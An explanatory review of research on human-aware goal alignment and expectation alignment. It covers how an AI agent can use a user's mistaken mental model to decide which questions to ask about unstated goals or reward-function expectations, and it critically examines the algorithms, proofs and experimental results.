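# Using a Person's Mental Model to Choose Questions About Their Goals

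## Why a request depends on what the user believes about the machine

People word a request to a machine based on what they think it can do and how they expect the task to go. If they are wrong about either, the request can leave out things they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) named this problem "human-aware goal alignment" in *Goal Alignment* and proposed that the machine should reason about the user's beliefs, including mistaken ones, to decide what to ask. Their work is part of research on value alignment, the area of AI safety that tries to make AI systems' objectives match what people want.

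In their example, a user asks a household robot for tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, and using them is the shortest way to carry out the request. The user had good leaves in mind but did not mention quality, perhaps because they forgot or because it never occurred to them that anyone would use the bad ones. The user also tells the robot to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves, and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, but the user does not know this. If the robot follows only the request, the user gets bad tea. It cannot follow the instructions, but they are still useful because they mention the good leaves, which the request did not.

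An "agent" is the AI system that does the task. The user's **mental model** is what the user believes about the agent's abilities, the effects of its actions and the state of the world. In the tea example, the user believes the robot can climb. The **agent model** is the agent's own description of the same things, which these papers treat as correct. The **specified goal** is what the user asked for, here tea. The **true goal** is everything the user wants from the outcome, here tea from good leaves and possibly more. The planning papers usually write "robot", but the same problem can arise with software. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) uses the example of a bank's chatbot. A customer asks it to pay the rent, expecting a credit card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees.

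In the tea story, the instructions fail because the user believes the robot can climb. How that belief led to the omission is less obvious. The user pictured only one way for the tea to get made, and a user who imagines the robot climbing the ladder for the good leaves has no reason to mention them.

### Goals, plans and policies

Mechergui and Sreedharan work in classical planning, a simple setting for multi-step decisions in which the outcome of every action is certain. A **fluent** is a yes-or-no fact about the world, such as "the tea is made". A state records which fluents are true, so ten fluents allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which make some fluents true and others false. Pouring the tea requires a full pot, makes "the cup is full" true and makes "the cup is empty" false. A **plan** is a sequence of actions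 that leads from the starting state to one in which every fluent in the goal is true. The ladder instructions are a plan in the user's mental model, but in the agent model they fail at the climb.

This gives an exact definition of the trouble, which Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, the conference version of their paper, state as follows. Write Gᴴ for the specified goal and G* for the true goal, and let T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) be the state that results when the agent carries out the action sequence π from its actual starting state Iᴿ under its actual rules Dᴿ. The specified goal is misaligned if some π exists for which

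T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*.

A request is misaligned if at least one plan does everything the user asked and still misses something the user wanted. The request for tea is misaligned even if the robot happens to pick the good leaves, because it could have picked others. The same request would be fine if the kitchen held only the good leaves.

When outcomes depend on chance, researchers use a **Markov decision process (MDP)**, which describes a task by its states, its actions, the chances of moving from one state to another and a reward for each state. In a commute, for example, the states are your location and the weather, the actions are cycling and taking the bus, the bus may or may not come, and arriving dry and on time earns a high reward. A fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough, because nobody knows in advance which states will occur. The solution is a **policy**,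 a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "cycle unless it is raining".

An agent also needs an assumption about how people choose before it can infer anything from what a person does or asks for. The usual assumption is **noisy rationality**, which means that people are more likely to choose better options. In its standard form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value), where β sets how reliably the person chooses better options. For example, suppose a person has two routes home, one of ten minutes and one of twelve, and each minute saved counts as one unit of value. With β = 1, the odds of taking the shorter route are e² to 1, a probability of about 88%. With β = 0, the person picks at random.

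Unlike noise, a mistaken belief can cause the same error every time. A commuter who wrongly thinks the short road is closed will take the long one every day. An agent that models errors only as noise would conclude that the commuter does not mind a longer trip, or likes the scenery. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models people with imperfect memory, makes the general point that acting optimally on a biased belief still produces poor behaviour.

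### Preferences, beliefs about the world, beliefs about the agent

So an agent may model at least three things about a user. The tea drinker prefers good leaves, believes something about the world (the leaves are out of reach without a ladder) and believes something about the agent (it can climb). Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, a review of 46 papers, use two models, one for the person's knowledge of the world, abilities and goals, and one for the person's picture of the agent. When the agent is asking questions, it helps to treat the goals separately, because the agent is trying to learn them and has to reason with the beliefs to do so.

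A user can understand the machine correctly and still have a false belief about the world. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who sees an error message about a missing Python package and tells a coding agent to reinstall it. The package is already there, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling changes nothing. Flawed instructions seem to be common. In an exploratory study of real coding conversations, Ruan and colleagues classed about 47% of user instructions as incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and the agent recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes unstated preferences as well as mistaken assumptions, so false beliefs account for only part of it.

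A user has beliefs about what the agent already knows as well as what it can physically do. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) models a user who chooses feedback according to what they think the AI system currently believes. On that account, a person who thinks the system already knows something has little reason to say it. The bank customer may be an example, since Sikes and Sreedharan suggest that the customer may have assumed the chatbot knew what they wanted.

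Most value alignment research tries to learn preferences directly. The work that begins with the tea robot uses the user's beliefs about the world and the agent to choose which questions to ask about preferences.

### Recalling a goal and recognising it

Mechergui and Sreedharan think general questions from the robot, such as "Is that all you want?", are bound to fail. The user wants the tea made with water but will never say so, because they cannot imagine making it any other way. They would answer a general question from the same understanding of the task that produced the incomplete request. "Would you mind if the tea were made without water?" can succeed because it raises a possibility the user had not imagined, and they only have to say whether it matters.

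Psychologists distinguish between recalling something and recognising it, and decision researchers had already measured the difference for goals. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), people listed their objectives for a decision that mattered to them and later identified which objectives were relevant to them. They had left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and they rated the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. A case study of strategic decisions at a high-tech firm showed the same pattern.

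The gap is sometimes smaller. *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight* reports a Swiss study in which 21 participants came up with about 82% of their goals unaided and recognised the other 18% only when shown a list. The full list had only eight goals, so there were fewer to miss.

"Bound to fail" is also a bit strong. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) traced the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of things that matter, and not thinking deeply enough within that range. They then tried several remedies. People produced more objectives, of no lower quality, when they were given the names of categories, and also when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. So an open question with a warning attached can work better than a bare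 one. It is hard to see how a warning would produce the water, though, because it prompts people to search harder through what they can think of, and in that case the alternative never comes to mind.

Much current software already relies on users recognising what they want when they see it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of tools for creative work with AI, finds that systems often produce a candidate and let the user react, even when the user already has a well-formed idea, because generating one takes little effort. This works for a picture or a paragraph. But if a chatbot pays the rent and overdraws the account, the customer may recognise the mistake instantly and still owe the overdraft fee. An agent whose actions have consequences needs to describe the possible result before it acts.

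The robot still has to choose which possibility to ask about. It could ask about the water, the cup, where the ladder ends up and many other fluents, but users would soon lose patience. The standard way to choose is by **value of information**, which is how much an answer is expected to improve what the agent can then do or know. A cook expecting a guest asks about allergies rather than the guest's favourite colour, because an allergy would change the menu.

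By this measure, the water question is easy to answer but nearly useless, since the robot was going to use water anyway. It is more useful to ask whether the user cares that the robot uses the ladder. If they do, the robot cannot give them what they want and can tell them so; otherwise, it can get the good leaves some other way. The robot can identify the ladder as something to ask about only because it can work out how the user pictures the job ending. Mechergui and Sreedharan's goal-alignment algorithm starts with this step.

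### Where the idea comes from

This topic combines two lines of research. The first is about how to infer a hidden objective, and its modern form goes back to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a game between a human and a robot, a type of model now known as an **assistance game**. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

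One of their examples shows how much a person's behaviour can depend on how they expect the robot to interpret it. The human can make two items in total, any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Considering only their own turn, they should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that starts with no idea of the preference and takes this choice at face value will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

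The technique works only if the person correctly understands how the robot draws conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this problem aside by looking for the best pair of policies the person and robot could follow if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, but real users have not coordinated with the robot in advance.

In **inverse reward design** the person writes down a reward function, and the agent treats it as evidence about what they want instead of as the final word. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target over dirt and grass. She rewards reaching the target and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, about which her reward function has nothing sensible to offer. The method assumes that Alice is noisily rational as a designer:

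P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour in the environment she had in mind).

In a world without lava, a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. So the agent cannot tell which one Alice meant, and if it plans cautiously, it goes round the lava.

Mechergui and Sreedharan object that none of this earlier work explicitly models how differences between the person's beliefs and the agent cause the misalignment. This criticism seems fair to assistance games but is less fair to inverse reward design, where Alice omits lava because she pictures a world without it, and the agent uses that fact. However, inverse reward design does take for granted her idea of how the robot will respond to a reward function, which is the kind of belief the tea drinker gets wrong.

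The other line of research, **human-aware planning**, models what people believe about the agent to explain its behaviour to them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives anywhere. An onlooker who does not know this sees a pointless extra step. The explanation, that moving requires a tucked arm, is the smallest correction to the onlooker's mental model that makes the robot's plan look like the best one available.

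Mechergui and Sreedharan describe their work as the reverse of this process. The agent uses the user's beliefs to reconstruct what the user expected, rather than correcting those beliefs so that the user understands the agent. It then tries to match the expected outcome and ignores the expected method, so the robot may fetch the good leaves without climbing a ladder.

Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that a robot has no direct access to a person's mental model and would have to learn it. To concentrate on explanations, they assumed that the robot already had this model, in the same format as its own. Mechergui and Sreedharan adopt the same assumption, so their robot starts with a complete description of what the user believes about its actions and the state of the kitchen.

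## Finding a missing goal from a plan the agent cannot follow

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, the robot uses the mental model and the ladder instructions to work out how the user imagines the job ending. That imagined ending should include everything the user wants, so the robot tries to reproduce all of it and asks questions only when it can't.

### What the agent knows and what it has to find

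In the formal version of the problem, the agent starts with seven things:

- Dᴿ and Iᴿ, the agent model
- Gᴴ, the specified goal
- Dᴴ and Iᴴ, the user's versions of Dᴿ and Iᴿ, which make up the mental model
- πᴴ, a plan that the user believes would do the job
- O, a way of asking the user whether any given fluent belongs to the true goal

Researchers call O an **oracle**, because it always gives the right answer. The agent has to find a plan πᴿ whose real outcome, T(πᴿ, Iᴿ, Dᴿ), contains every fluent in the true goal G*, if such a plan exists, and it should ask as few questions as possible along the way. The agent cannot see G*, but two assumptions confine it:

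Gᴴ ⊆ G* ⊆ T(πᴴ, Iᴴ, Dᴴ).

The left half means the user wants everything they asked for. The right half means the user's plan would achieve everything they want if the world worked the way they think it does. The robot can't climb, but if it could, the ladder plan would produce a good cup of tea.

The second assumption is quite demanding, because the user has to describe a complete way of doing the job that covers the wishes they left out of the request. If a user likes sugar in their tea but leaves it out of both the request and the description, the agent will never ask about it, because the tea in the user's imagined ending has none. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that other research on value alignment relies on a similar idea, that people who cannot specify what they want can still recognise a good outcome and may be able to work out how to reach it.

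The definition also considers only the final state, which Mechergui and Sreedharan describe as a starting point in a short 2023 version of the work. Goals can still cover earlier events, because a fluent can record that something happened. For example, "the robot used the ladder" becomes true when the robot climbs it and stays true to the end. A goal lists only fluents that must be true, so it cannot directly forbid side effects, and a robot could break a shelf while making tea and still achieve its goal. Adding the opposite fluent, "the shelf is intact", lets the goal rule this out.

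### How hard the problem is

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such problems quickly in every case.

The proof turns any planning problem into a goal-alignment problem. The planning problem becomes the agent model, and its goal becomes the true goal. The user believes that the agent has a magic action, which needs no preparation and makes the entire goal true at once. The user's plan consists of this one action, so it doesn't help the agent work out how to reach the goal. The agent may ask one question for every fluent, so it can learn the whole goal. It can then satisfy the user exactly when the original planning problem has a solution. Earlier work had shown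 that deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so goal alignment is at least that hard.

Mechergui and Sreedharan take this as a sign that the problem remains difficult even after they remove chance, reward functions and other complications. They are right, but the difficulty in the proof comes entirely from planning. The agent may ask about everything, so the proof does not show that choosing good questions is hard. Planning software often handles problems that are intractable in the worst case well, and in their tests the whole procedure took between 0.7 and 35 seconds.

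### Simulating the user's plan

The agent first runs the user's plan in the mental model, starting from the state the user thinks the kitchen is in and applying each action with the effects the user thinks it has. For the ladder plan, call the resulting state S. It contains "the tea is made", which the user asked for, and also "the tea is made from good leaves", "the tea contains water", "the ladder is next to the cupboard" and "the robot used the ladder". The user wants some of these, and the rest are by-products of how they pictured the job, but the agent doesn't yet know which are which.

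S contains the user's true goal, so any plan that achieves all of S will satisfy the user, whichever parts they care about. The agent makes two checks before asking anything. If it cannot achieve even the specified goal, it reports that no plan exists. If it can find any plan that achieves everything in S, it carries out that plan without asking questions.

For example, suppose the user thinks the robot can reach the good leaves from the floor, but it needs a stool, so the user's plan fails in the agent model. The robot can still use the stool, put it back and leave the kitchen in the state the user imagined. The user gets good tea without mentioning the leaves or answering any questions. This relies on the mental model being right, since an error in it can put the wrong fluents into S.

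Opposite fluents make this step stricter. The shelf is intact at the end of the user's imagined plan, so "the shelf is intact" is in S, and the agent will protect the shelf without being told to. But if every fluent has an opposite, S specifies whether each fact about the kitchen is true or false. The agent can then skip the questions only if it can reproduce the imagined ending exactly, so better protection against side effects will probably require more questions.

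In the ladder version of the story, the agent cannot achieve all of S because it cannot make "the robot used the ladder" true, so it has to ask a question.

### Estimating what the user wants

The candidates for a question are the fluents in S that the user did not request, which Mechergui and Sreedharan write as S \ Gᴴ. The agent gives each candidate f a value:

V_Q(f) = p(f ∈ G*) × V(f ∈ G*) + (1 − p(f ∈ G*)) × V(f ∉ G*).

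Here p(f ∈ G*) is the probability that f is part of the true goal, V(f ∈ G*) is the value of learning that it is, and V(f ∉ G*) is the value of learning that it isn't. The formula averages the values of the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

The probability comes from a method for goal recognition, the task of inferring what someone is trying to do from their actions. If the user only wanted tea, they could have given a shorter plan. A fluent that accounts for the extra steps is more likely to be something they want. In symbols,

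p(f ∈ G*) ∝ e^(−β × |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|),

where C counts the actions in a plan, πᴴ is the plan the user gave and π_f is the shortest plan in the mental model that achieves the specified goal together with f. β is the same measure of reliability as in noisy rationality.

In the kitchen, the user's plan has five actions. Suppose the user knows about the poor leaves, so that the mental model also contains a two-step plan, which is to take the near leaves and make the tea. With β = 1, the weights come out as follows:

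| Fluent | Shortest plan that includes it | Difference from the user's five steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot used the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder is next to the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The good leaves and the use of the ladder have the highest weights, as Mechergui and Sreedharan report for their own version. The weights still need scaling to become probabilities, but the paper does not give the scaling constant.

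Water ranks last, although the user certainly wants it. Every way of making tea includes water, so wanting it doesn't explain any of the extra steps. The formula can detect only wishes that add steps to the plan the user imagines, so it can miss the wishes people never think to mention, which often add none.

The formula also works only if the user knew of a shorter plan and chose not to use it. If the user believes that the good leaves are the only ones in the house, their five-step plan is the shortest way to make any tea. Every fluent in the table then has a weight of 1, so the plan can't be used to tell which of them matter, even though this is a clear case of a false belief causing an omission. The upper bound still works here because the good leaves are still in S.

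### Estimating what an answer is worth

An answer is most useful if it settles whether the agent can satisfy the user. Ideally, V would be the probability that, after the answer, the agent knows either that it cannot achieve the true goal or that one plan is sure to achieve it. Calculating even the first part exactly means checking, for every possible true goal, whether the agent can achieve it. With 55 candidate fluents, 2⁵⁴ possible goals (about 18 million billion) contain any given fluent, and each check is a planning problem.

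Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore use a shortcut. Let F̂ be the set of fluents in S that the agent cannot make true together. If the user wants all of them, the goal is definitely out of reach. Treating the fluents as independent, the probability of this is the product of their individual probabilities. The approximate values are:

- V(f ∈ G*) = 1 if the agent cannot achieve f at all, and otherwise the product of p over every fluent in F̂
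- V(f ∉ G*) = the product of p over every fluent in F̂ except f

They show that these values never overstate the usefulness of an answer, provided the probabilities are independent. In the short version from 2023, Mechergui and Sreedharan also assumed that if the agent can achieve fluents individually, it can achieve any combination of them, and they conceded that this assumption often fails.

The assumption that fluents are independent is doubtful even in the kitchen example. The good leaves and the use of the ladder both score highly because of the same extra steps. If the user confirms that they want the good leaves, that explains the whole detour, and the robot has much less reason to think that they care about the ladder for its own sake. The formula doesn't account for this because it scores each fluent separately.

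### One question about the ladder

Now suppose that the ladder is the only obstacle, so F̂ contains just "the robot used the ladder", and that its probability is 0.4. If the user says yes, the answer is worth 1, because the robot knows it cannot satisfy them. If the user says no, the product runs over an empty set, which by convention equals 1. This is the right value, since the robot can do everything else. So the question about the ladder is worth

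0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.

For any other fluent, such as the good leaves, neither answer removes the obstacle. Each answer is worth 0.4, so the question is also worth 0.4, however likely the user is to want good leaves. The robot therefore asks about the ladder first.

The probability of f also cancels for every fluent f outside F̂, because V(f ∈ G*) and V(f ∉ G*) are equal. The water question therefore has exactly the same value as the one about the leaves. Estimates of what the user wants affect the order of the questions only among the fluents that stand in the agent's way, and with one obstacle, as here, they don't affect it at all.

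The choice of question matters more when fluents conflict with each other. Suppose the user forgets that pouring the tea empties the pot, so they imagine a full cup and a pot that is still full, and there are leaves for only one pot. The robot can deliver either, but not both. If the user cares about the full cup with probability 0.8 and the full pot with probability 0.1, the product is 0.08. Asking about the pot then has a value of 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.728, and asking about the cup has a value of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.084. The robot therefore asks about the pot and, if the answer is no, as it expects, pours the tea. In a conflict like this, the highest-value question is about the fluent the user is least likely to want, because giving it up resolves the conflict. But if there are three or more fluents that the robot cannot achieve even one at a time, the highest-value question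 is about the one the user is most likely to want, because a yes would immediately show that the robot cannot achieve the user's goal.

### When the agent stops asking

The agent ranks the candidates once and works down the list. Mechergui and Sreedharan give three conditions for stopping:

1. The user says yes to a fluent that the agent cannot achieve.
2. The agent cannot achieve the specified goal together with all the fluents the user has said yes to.
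3. The agent has a plan that achieves the specified goal, every fluent the user has said yes to and every fluent it has not yet asked about.

Under the first two conditions, the agent reports that no acceptable plan exists. Under the third, it carries out the plan. Only a yes answer can trigger the first two conditions. The third can be triggered only by a no, because a yes leaves the agent with just as much to achieve as before. If the process doesn't end early, the agent asks about every candidate and then knows the true goal. The algorithm therefore always finds an acceptable plan if there is one.

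Under the third condition, the agent may also do things that nobody wants. After the user says they don't care whether the robot uses the ladder, "the ladder is next to the cupboard" is still on the robot's list, and the robot can achieve it. So the robot fetches the good leaves by some other means, but also carries over a ladder it cannot climb and leaves it by the cupboard. The problem's definition counts questions and ignores the cost of the agent's plan, so this is the right choice by that standard because it saves a question. The waste is small here, but in a task where each extra action costs money or carries some risk, asking one more question could easily be better.

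By these rules, the robot should always finish the tea example after one question. Mechergui and Sreedharan's description matches this, with the robot finding a plan once it has asked about the ladder. But they report that over ten runs their algorithm asked an average of 4.2 questions and a maximum of eight. Mechergui's 2024 master's thesis repeats both figures, and neither account explains why the algorithm asked more than one question. The maximum suggests a list of about eight fluents. If so, an agent asking in random order would need 4.5 questions on average to reach the ladder, which is close to the reported average. Perhaps the program's ranking did not put the ladder first, or the test problem had more obstacles than the description mentions.

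### Twenty-five planning problems

For the main experiment, Mechergui and Sreedharan took five problems from each of five standard domains used in planning competitions. The domains involve stacking blocks (Blocksworld), making deliveries (Driverlog and Logistics), moving passengers between floors (Elevators), and collecting samples and images with planetary rovers (Rover).

The true goal was the one supplied with each competition problem. To make the specified goal, the researchers deleted one fluent from it at random. The agent model was the original description of the domain. To make the mental model, they deleted some preconditions at random, so the simulated user thought some actions were possible when they weren't. They also deleted some of the effects that make fluents false, so the user overlooked things the actions would undo. The agent received this mental model in full, and a program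 that knew the true goal answered the agent's questions. The researchers set β to 1 and ran each problem ten times.

For each of the five problems, the table shows how many fluents the agent could have asked about and, below that, how many it did ask about on average.

| Domain | | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Candidates | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
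| | Asked | 6.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Driverlog | Candidates | 21 | 24 | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| | Asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | Candidates | 25 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| | Asked | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Logistics | Candidates | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| | Asked | 10.8 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Rover | Candidates | 46 | 42 | 55 | 55 | 69 |
| | Asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29.3 | 0 |

The agent needed no questions in 13 of the 25 problems. In Blocksworld, it asked only slightly fewer questions than it would have by asking about everything. One Rover problem took 29.3 questions out of a possible 55. Since the specified goal was missing only one fluent, the user would have answered no to nearly every question.

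Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the method works best when there are many fluents and asking about all of them would be hopeless. The results partly support this. In the problems that needed questions, the agent asked about 82% to 95% of the candidates in Blocksworld and Logistics, and about 28% to 61% in the other three domains, which have longer lists. But the most striking successes in the large domains are the problems where the agent asked nothing, so they don't show how well it chooses questions.

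### How much the choice of questions helped

Across all 25 problems there were 598 candidate fluents, and the agent asked about 121 of them on average, so it avoided about 477 questions. It asked no questions in 13 of the problems, which account for 406 of the questions avoided, or 85%. In these problems the agent simulated the user's plan, found that it could achieve everything in the imagined ending, and stopped without using the formulas for probability and value. This is good evidence for the upper bound, at least when the agent has the correct mental model.

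Driverlog shows how the zeros could arise. A user might forget that a truck needs a driver. The agent can then put a driver in the truck, deliver the package and have the driver walk back, which leaves everything where the user pictured it. But if the user forgets that a truck leaves one place when it drives to another, they will imagine it in both places. No plan can put it in both, so the agent has to ask which location matters.

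In the other 12 problems, the agent asked about 121 of 192 candidates, or 63%. The paper compares this with asking about every candidate, which is a weak test because an agent that asked in random order, with the same stopping conditions, would also often finish early. If a single fluent is the obstacle, a random order over n candidates reaches it after (n + 1)/2 questions on average. For the difficult Rover problem, that is 28 questions, compared with 29.3 for the ranking. For the Driverlog problem, it is 12, compared with 14.1. The ranking looks clearly better than chance on this measure only in the last Elevators problem, where it took 6.7 questions, compared with 12.5 for a random order.

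This comparison may be unfair to the ranking, because the problems may have contained several obstacles. If the agent has to clear two separate obstacles, a random order over 55 fluents takes about 37 questions, so the ranking's 29.3 would be an improvement. But if two fluents conflict and the user can give up either, a random order takes only about 19. We can't tell from the published results which case applies. The paper doesn't include a random-order baseline on the same problems, which would have settled the matter.

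The spread of the results is another reason for doubt. On the Rover problem, the number of questions had a standard deviation of 11.9 over ten runs, but a fixed ranking of the same fluents, with the same user, should give the same number every time. Ties may explain the variation. Every fluent outside F̂ has the same value, so if many fluents are tied and the program breaks ties at random, the agent may ask many of its questions in random order. The published table also contains at least one error. It gives a Blocksworld problem an average of 3.8 questions with a standard deviation of zero, which is impossible because ten identical whole numbers cannot average 3.8.

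A more basic limitation is that the agent never revises the ranking. Suppose the user imagines two impossible endings at once: a full cup with a full pot, and a truck in two places. If the user says they don't care about the pot, the question about the cup becomes pointless. But it may be next on the list, ahead of both questions about the truck, and the agent will still ask it. Recalculating the values after each answer would avoid this but would take more computing time.

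The simulated users were also easy to deal with in some ways. The researchers only deleted restrictions, so every user thought the agent's job was easier than it was, and no user underestimated the agent. The planner produced the shortest plans available, so users never gave a roundabout plan for no reason. This is the best case for a formula that treats extra steps as meaningful. Each true goal came from a solvable competition problem, so the agent could always achieve it. The experiment therefore never tested the first two stopping conditions, which require the agent to recognise that it can't give the user what they want.

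### Changing the kitchen instead of asking

The difference between the ending the user imagines and the one the agent produces can also guide changes to the environment. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) defines a measure of this difference, called goal state divergence, and looks for the smallest set of environment changes that will reduce it. In the tea example, someone could move the good leaves to a low shelf before the robot starts work. When the divergence cannot be calculated directly, the method uses the largest and smallest values it could take. Sikes (2025) pursued the same approach in a master's thesis supervised by Sreedharan, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*. The approach suits a kitchen or a warehouse, where a robot repeats the same jobs and a one-off change can prevent the same misunderstanding every time.

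## Finding the expectations behind a reward function

In goal alignment, the user gives the agent a goal and a plan they believe would achieve it, and the agent uses the plan and the user's mental model to work out what end state the user has in mind. People who build AI systems often write a reward function instead, which scores states or actions and leaves the agent to find the behaviour that scores best. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extend their approach to reward functions. They assume the user wants certain things to happen and writes a reward function believing it will lead the agent to make them happen. If the agent knows the user's mental model, it can work backwards from the reward function to what the user expected.

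### Expectations as visits to states

Mechergui and Sreedharan split an MDP into its reward function and everything else, which they call the domain. The domain includes the starting state and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The mental model Dᴴ and the agent model Dᴿ are domains with the same states and starting state, but an action can have different effects in each.

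They describe behaviour by its **occupancy frequency**, which is how often a policy π visits a state s, with later visits counting for less:

x(s) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s at step t).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot starts in the kitchen, crosses the hall and then stays in the study. The kitchen has an occupancy frequency of 1, the hall 0.9, and the study 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The paper describes these numbers as lying between 0 and 1, which would require multiplying them by 1 − γ, but its equations leave out that step. The omission doesn't affect the method, which only checks whether each number is zero.

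The **expectation set** is a list of limits on these frequencies. Each entry has the form ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩, where Sₑ is a set of states, O is a relation such as "=" or ">", and k is a number. "The robot must stay out of the nursery" becomes ⟨{nursery}, =, 0⟩, and "the robot must get to the study" becomes ⟨{study}, >, 0⟩. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this format because it can express most wishes about which states the agent should visit and how often. They don't assume that people have such lists in mind. A wish about order, such as watering the plants before locking up, needs extra states that record what the robot has already done.

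The user could write out the list, but it might be very long, whereas a reward function can be a few lines of code. The user would also leave out any state they thought was impossible, such as the robot standing on the table.

### When a reward function is misspecified

A reward function R is **human-sufficient** if it looks right to the user, meaning that every policy they think the agent might choose under R would meet all their expectations in the mental model. A human-sufficient R is **misspecified** if at least one policy that is optimal for R in the agent model fails to meet an expectation there, just as one bad possibility is enough to make goals misaligned.

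These definitions allow for several kinds of human error. The user may be wrong about the domain, may wrongly predict which policy the agent will choose, or may misjudge a policy's outcomes, especially when chance is involved. The main algorithm handles only the first kind and assumes that the user correctly identifies all the optimal policies in their mental model. Mechergui and Sreedharan also leave out bugs and slips in writing the reward function.

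The agent's task is to find an **expectation-aligned** policy, which meets every expectation in the agent model, or to recognise that there isn't one.

### Two switches

The main theorem is that in some cases every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. The proof uses an agent with two switches, A and B. One switch takes the agent to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing more after pressing either. The user wants the agent to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one. They believe A leads to the safe state, but in fact B does.

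Since the agent acts only once, a reward function here consists of two numbers, r(A) for pressing A and r(B) for pressing B.

1. For the reward function to look right to the user, pressing A must be the only optimal choice, so r(A) > r(B).
2. In the agent model, pressing A is then also the only optimal choice, and it leads to the unsafe state.
3. If r(B) > r(A), the agent reaches safety, but the user would reject the reward function because they think B is the dangerous switch.

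A tie between the switches doesn't help, even if the user assumes that the agent would break it in favour of A. Both switches are then optimal in the agent model, and a reward function is misspecified if even one optimal policy leads to the unsafe state. So no reward function both looks right to the user and guarantees what they want.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense here to look for a single "true" reward function. To the user, r(A) > r(B) is the true one, since in their mental model it produces exactly the behaviour they want. But an agent that recovered it perfectly would still press the wrong switch, and if the agent proposed the reward function that works, the user would reject it. They want the agent to look for the user's expectations instead, because reaching the safe state and avoiding the unsafe one mean the same thing in both models.

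The proof depends on attaching rewards to the presses. If the agent instead received a reward of 1 for being in the safe state, the user would approve, expecting the agent to press A, and the agent would press B and end up safe. One reward function would then work in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards only to states in their own experiments, so the two-switch example doesn't prove the theorem there.

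The theorem still holds for rewards on states, but it needs a different example. Suppose a user wants a robot to visit rooms a and b, and believes that the only path runs through a and ends in b. A reward for being in b looks right to them. In the agent model, the robot can also go straight to b or stay in a forever. If b gives more reward than a, the robot skips a. If a gives more, it never leaves a. If they give the same reward, it has no reason to visit both. If the state also records which rooms the robot has visited, the user can solve this by rewarding it for having visited both.

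Mechergui and Sreedharan also say that the theorem rules out inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one. That seems too strong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent interpret the reward function in the world its designer had in mind, which could be the mental model. In that world, a reward for pressing A and a reward for ending up safe lead to the same behaviour, so the agent would consider both possible. In the agent model, the two rewards lead to pressing different switches, so the agent would know that it had something to ask about. The theorem is a strong argument against choosing one reward function and optimising it, but a weaker one against continuing to consider several. Mechergui and Sreedharan accept that recovering the user's reward function is enough when it produces the same occupancy frequencies in both models.

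### Listing the candidates

To turn this into an algorithm, Mechergui and Sreedharan consider only two kinds of expectation: states the agent must avoid and states it must visit at some point. Low and high rewards don't reliably identify these states because people also use rewards to steer the agent, for example by giving it points for passing a landmark they don't care about. People also leave states out of the reward function when they think the agent will certainly reach them or never will.

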